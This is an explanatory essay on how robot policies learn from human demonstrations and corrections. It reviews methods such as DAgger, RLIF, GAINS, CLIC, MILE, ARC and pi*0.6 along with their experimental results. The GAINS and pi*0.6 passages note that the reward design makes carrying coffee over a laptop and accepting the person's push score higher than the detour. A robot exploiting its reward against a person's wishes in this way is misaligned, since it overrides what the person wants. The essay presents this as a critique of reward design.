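Many current robots learn a policy directly and don't use a list of features, so they can't have a feature missing from the list. The policy is a large neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movements. Engineers train it on demonstrations and then on interventions, without writing down what the person might care about.

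A robot that only copied the demonstrations would probably have done better with the person who demonstrated path B five times to keep coffee away from their body. After somebody moved the laptop, it might well have kept to path B, which was still the right one. But if the person moves their chair next to path B, the robot will probably still take that path and carry the coffee close to them. Its cameras can see the chair, but the chair stood in the same place in all five demonstrations, so nothing in the data connects it with the route.

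### From copying to interactive correction

An older problem with copying is that errors accumulate. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and one mistake puts it in a situation no demonstration covered, where everything it does is wrong. In a 100-step task, it will take about 37 wrong steps on average. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, the average would be one.

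Good demonstrators rarely drift off course, so their demonstrations rarely show how to get back. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to fix this. The robot runs its own policy, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the robot retrains on the old and new data. After a few rounds, the data cover the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. People find it hard to name the right movement for an arm they aren't controlling, so a 2019 version, HG-DAgger, lets them watch and take over when they see fit. Most of the methods below use this arrangement.

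Interventions can help more than a similar amount of extra demonstrations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, gave a robot 30 demonstrations of assembling a small round table, then added either 30 more or a similar amount of data from interventions. The robot succeeded more often with the interventions, under both learning methods they tried. It failed mainly when inserting one part into another, and most of the interventions came at that step. The demonstrations, by contrast, spent 41% of their time on tightening the parts, which was not the main source of failures.

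It is less clear what the robot should learn from an intervention. Suppose the arm is about to pass over the laptop when the person takes control and steers it around. The robot could copy what the person did, avoid what it was doing before they stepped in, or use the intervention in some less direct way. Each choice assumes something different about the person.

### Copying the correction

The simplest assumption is that the person's movement was right. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot can learn under this assumption from very little data. They trained an arm on eight demonstrations for each of three tasks: placing a cube on a box, pouring from a cup, and turning a cup upright. For each task they picked four situations in which the arm nearly always failed, and a person nudged it through each one ten times using a virtual-reality controller. The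 original network stayed fixed. A small add-on with about 10,000 parameters learned to reproduce the nudges, and another small network learned when to switch it on.

Across the twelve difficult situations, successes rose from 4 to 102 out of 120. Retraining the whole network on the same data produced 115 successes, but took 53 minutes instead of 30 and over four times as much memory. From 30 ordinary starting positions, the two versions did about equally well.

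Two situations accounted for 15 of the add-on's 18 remaining failures. In one, the cup was shorter than the one the robot had learned with. In the other, two nearby positions of the cube needed nudges in different directions, and the add-on applied the correction for one position at the other. The retrained network succeeded every time in both situations, so the nudges contained enough information, but the add-on was too limited to use it. Retraining doesn't help if the nudge itself was wrong, because the robot will copy the mistake.

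### An intervention as a sign of failure

If people's corrections are clumsy, the robot can ignore how they moved and learn from the fact that they stepped in. RLIF (2024) does this with reinforcement learning. The robot receives a penalty for the step just before each intervention and learns to avoid these penalties. It can become better at the task than the person correcting it, but the method relies on people stepping in at the right moment.

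In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent that moment is. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. Over half of the marked times differed by more than a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Watching the same video repeatedly should, if anything, have made the operators more consistent.

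Because of this, the same movement sometimes leads to a penalty and sometimes doesn't. GAINS therefore estimates the whole range of results each movement could have, while RLIF estimates only the average. While learning, the robot picks the movement with the best average over its worse outcomes. Suppose one movement leads to a total reward of 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The first has the better overall average, 4.5. But over the worst 70% of outcomes, it averages about 2.1, so the robot picks the second.

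On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB connector, GAINS reached over 90% success within an hour. In simulation, it did much better than RLIF on the two harder tasks. In those simulations, people chose only when to intervene and trained policies supplied the corrective movements, so the comparison is mostly about timing. GAINS doesn't estimate how late a person tends to react. If someone always reacts three seconds after an error, GAINS penalizes the wrong movement, although reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to earlier movements.

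GAINS has an objective too, because its designers chose the rewards. In the real experiments, the robot received 10 for success, −1 just before an intervention and −0.05 for every other step. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a detour that adds more than 20 steps loses more reward than the intervention it avoids. If the way around the laptop is that much longer, the plan with the highest total reward is to go over the laptop and be pushed.

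### Better than what the robot was going to do

A more cautious assumption is that the person's action was better than the robot's, though perhaps not the best. This alone gives a flexible network too little guidance, because many policies can rank the person's action above the robot's and still mostly choose some other action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) tested PVP, a method of this kind, on four simulated tasks. With accurate corrections, PVP succeeded 44% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place and never succeeded at the other three tasks.

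Their own method, CLIC, assumes that the good actions are somewhere near the person's. In one version, it draws a circle around the person's action, with a radius that is a fixed fraction of the distance to the robot's action. Suppose the robot was about to move the cup 2 centimetres forward and the person moved it 2 centimetres sideways. The two actions are about 2.8 centimetres apart, so if the fraction is a half, every movement that ends within 1.4 centimetres of the person's is acceptable. As the robot gets better, the two actions get closer together and the circle shrinks. Training then moves the policy towards

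target probability of an action ∝ current probability × how well the action fits the circle

This again uses Bayes' rule, but applies it to actions instead of objectives. The table shows average success over the four tasks. The comparison method copies corrections using a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random movements and refines them step by step.

| Method | Accurate corrections | Corrections with random errors |
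|---|---|---|
| CLIC with circles | 97% | 94% |
| Copying with a diffusion policy | 96% | 34% |
| PVP | 11% | 4% |

(These averages come from the results for each task. The paper prints some of them slightly differently, including 6.6% instead of 11% for PVP.)

CLIC's large advantage with random errors may not carry over fully to people, because a program gave the corrections. The program's errors grew with the distance between its action and the robot's, and CLIC's circles grow in the same way. A person with shaky hands makes errors of about the same size however wrong the robot is, and a consistent error in one direction shifts the whole circle that way.

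*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* applies the same idea to diffusion policies that plan a short series of movements at once. While the person is in control, the robot keeps computing what it would have done, so every moment provides a pair of actions, the person's and the robot's. In one test, a real arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one from 40 hard starting positions. After 50 demonstrations, neither the new method nor plain copying succeeded from any of them. After training that included 40 more episodes with interventions, the new method succeeded from 35 and copying from 23. The interventions had all corrected a robot that was using the new method, which may have given that method some advantage.

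### What did the person expect the robot to do?

*MILE*, which models people as stepping in when they expect a failure, also learns from the times when they leave the robot alone. Its formula is

probability of stepping in = Φ(expected improvement − c)

The expected improvement is how much better the person's own action would be than what they think the robot will do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ turns the expected improvement minus c into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 84%. If c is 1, a person takes over 98% of the time when they expect an improvement of 3, and 31% of the time when they expect an improvement of 0.5.

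Whether a person corrects the robot depends on what they expect it to do. If they wrongly expect the arm to go around the laptop, they won't correct it as it heads straight for the laptop. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore train one network as the robot's policy and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do.

To measure the improvement without a separate objective, they assume that the person follows the Boltzmann model. The difference in value between two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the policy makes going around the laptop 20 times as likely as going over it, going around is better by ln(20), or about 3. The policy therefore contains an implicit objective, and the method depends on the same assumption about people as robots that infer an objective explicitly.

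This method reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories each on a real arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. The other methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, this method's formula predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. The simulated comparisons are weaker evidence, because the simulated people followed the method's own formula. The formula also depends only on the present moment, while the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study reacted to a stretch of stalled progress.

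### Using corrections to decide where to explore

A robot can also use corrections to narrow down its own trial and error. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a humanoid robot that had learned three precise tasks by imitating demonstrations. It usually got close to finishing, then failed. In eight to ten runs per task, a person added small adjustments to its movements. The robot learned to recognise when an adjustment was likely from the moments just before each one, and it learned which joints people tended to move together from the adjustments themselves. It then experimented only at such moments and with those combinations of joints, and a reward for success determined which adjustments it kept.

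The researchers compared this method, ARC, with copying the adjustments. The table shows successes in 12 trials.

| Task | Before | Copying the adjustments | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying made the robot worse at stacking trays. Singh and her co-authors point out that a correction suits the situation where the person made it, and that a sensible-looking movement can still knock something over later. But part of ARC's advantage may come from its limits. The copying version could adjust all seven joints freely, while ARC could adjust only two or three combinations. The researchers also trained a copying version with the same limits. Its proposed adjustments were much larger than ARC's, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

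In ten runs without a person, a version that learned from the moments during the adjustments never recognised that an adjustment was needed. The version that learned from the moments before the adjustments recognised the need in all ten. This fits the finding that the moments before a push are informative, though the researchers warn that people differ in when they step in.

*BEE* (2026) also combines corrections with trial and error but stays closer to what the person did. It estimates how consistent the corrections are in each direction of movement, and keeps the robot near the person's actions only where they are consistent. With the same amount of data, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. As with Merker and colleagues' method, though, the corrections may vary in something the person cares about but finds hard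 to control.

### Corrections in large robot models

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, writes that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that reliable success is very hard to reach this way. Its paper *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds interventions and the robot's own attempts to the demonstrations. The researchers first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it separately for tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

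A second network predicts how long the robot will take to finish successfully. The researchers label an action "positive" if it improves on that prediction by enough, and "negative" otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action along with their labels, and it always receives the label "positive" when the robot works by itself. This lets it learn from poor attempts without repeating them. The researchers label every saved intervention "positive" regardless of the prediction, though they acknowledge that people's corrections aren't always the best possible and that taking over can disrupt the task.

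The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. On espresso and the hardest laundry, the final training with the robot's own attempts and corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from corrections. For boxes, each round used 600 attempts without a person and 360 with interventions. For T-shirt folding, successes per hour still rose by about 50% without any interventions.

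This method does have a stated objective: each step carries a penalty of 1, a failed attempt carries a much larger one, and people decide what counts as failure. If the coffee arrives safely either way, the short path over the laptop scores better than the detour. The interventions would teach the robot to go around, while its own quick trips over the laptop would get positive labels. A person who doesn't want coffee carried over the laptop could resolve this by having every such trip counted as a failure, but then somebody has to know about the preference and label the attempts that way.

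The researchers did something like this with T-shirts. They counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up, and started with the shirt laid out in a way that often led to a wrong fold. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. So the method can teach a specific requirement thoroughly, but 1,200 attempts is a lot to teach a robot one person's preference about coffee.

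Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) replaces the separate specialists with a single model that matches their success rates and is sometimes faster. It learns from good and bad attempts labeled for speed and quality. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer much more effectively when a person talked it through the task step by step. People could teach personal preferences this way with much less effort, if the model follows "go around the laptop" as readily as it follows instructions about an air fryer.

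### What the robot still assumes

For many tasks, learning a policy directly is the better choice. Nobody has a good list of features for folding a crumpled shirt, and a robot with such a list would still have to plan every movement of the cloth. Most of the corrections in these experiments also fixed failures that anyone would recognise, such as a missed grasp or a crooked tray, so they provide little evidence about preferences that differ from person to person. The collar comes closest to testing such a preference, but the researchers built that preference into the definition of success.

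The choice of inputs limits the robot in much the same way as a list of features does. The laundry and espresso robots had three cameras, one at the base and one on each wrist. If someone is sitting out of view of all three, the robot can't learn to keep coffee away from that person. It also can't tell from a picture that a chipped mug is an heirloom.

Even when the cameras show what matters, the training data must separate it from everything else. Otherwise, a policy can learn the wrong cue, as learned objectives did when the larger cube was always red. More varied data helps, and large models have far more of it than any household could provide. For example, Physical Intelligence halved the number of interventions per load of laundry by adding a partner company's data to the model's early training. But that data can't show where a particular person likes to sit, or that they mind having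 coffee carried past them.

A policy is also harder to check for mistakes than a learned objective. If a robot's objective gives zero weight to its distance from a person's body, an engineer can read the weight and see the problem. With a policy, the engineer has to test the robot in many scenes and watch what it does. The engineer can inspect the rewards used in training, but they describe success at the task, and the robot may have learned much of its behaviour from demonstrations that those rewards don't explain.

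The test of situational confidence doesn't transfer easily either, because it needs a set of objectives to compare. A single policy can give the probability of the person's action, but a low probability shows only that the robot would have done something else, which is true of every useful correction. Welte and colleagues describe Diff-DAgger, which triggers an intervention when the robot's planned movement strays from what it learned from the expert. This can catch unfamiliar situations, but a person sitting in their usual chair is familiar to the robot even if it has never learned that they mind the coffee.

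Some researchers are therefore adding explanations back. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person corrects the robot and describes what they intended, and a model that handles images and language proposes reasons for the correction. With five to eight corrections per task, the robot completed 61.0% of its real-world tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method, and applied what it had learned to new objects and scenes. These reasons are hypotheses about what the person wants, so the right one can again be missing, but a person could read them and notice that it is.
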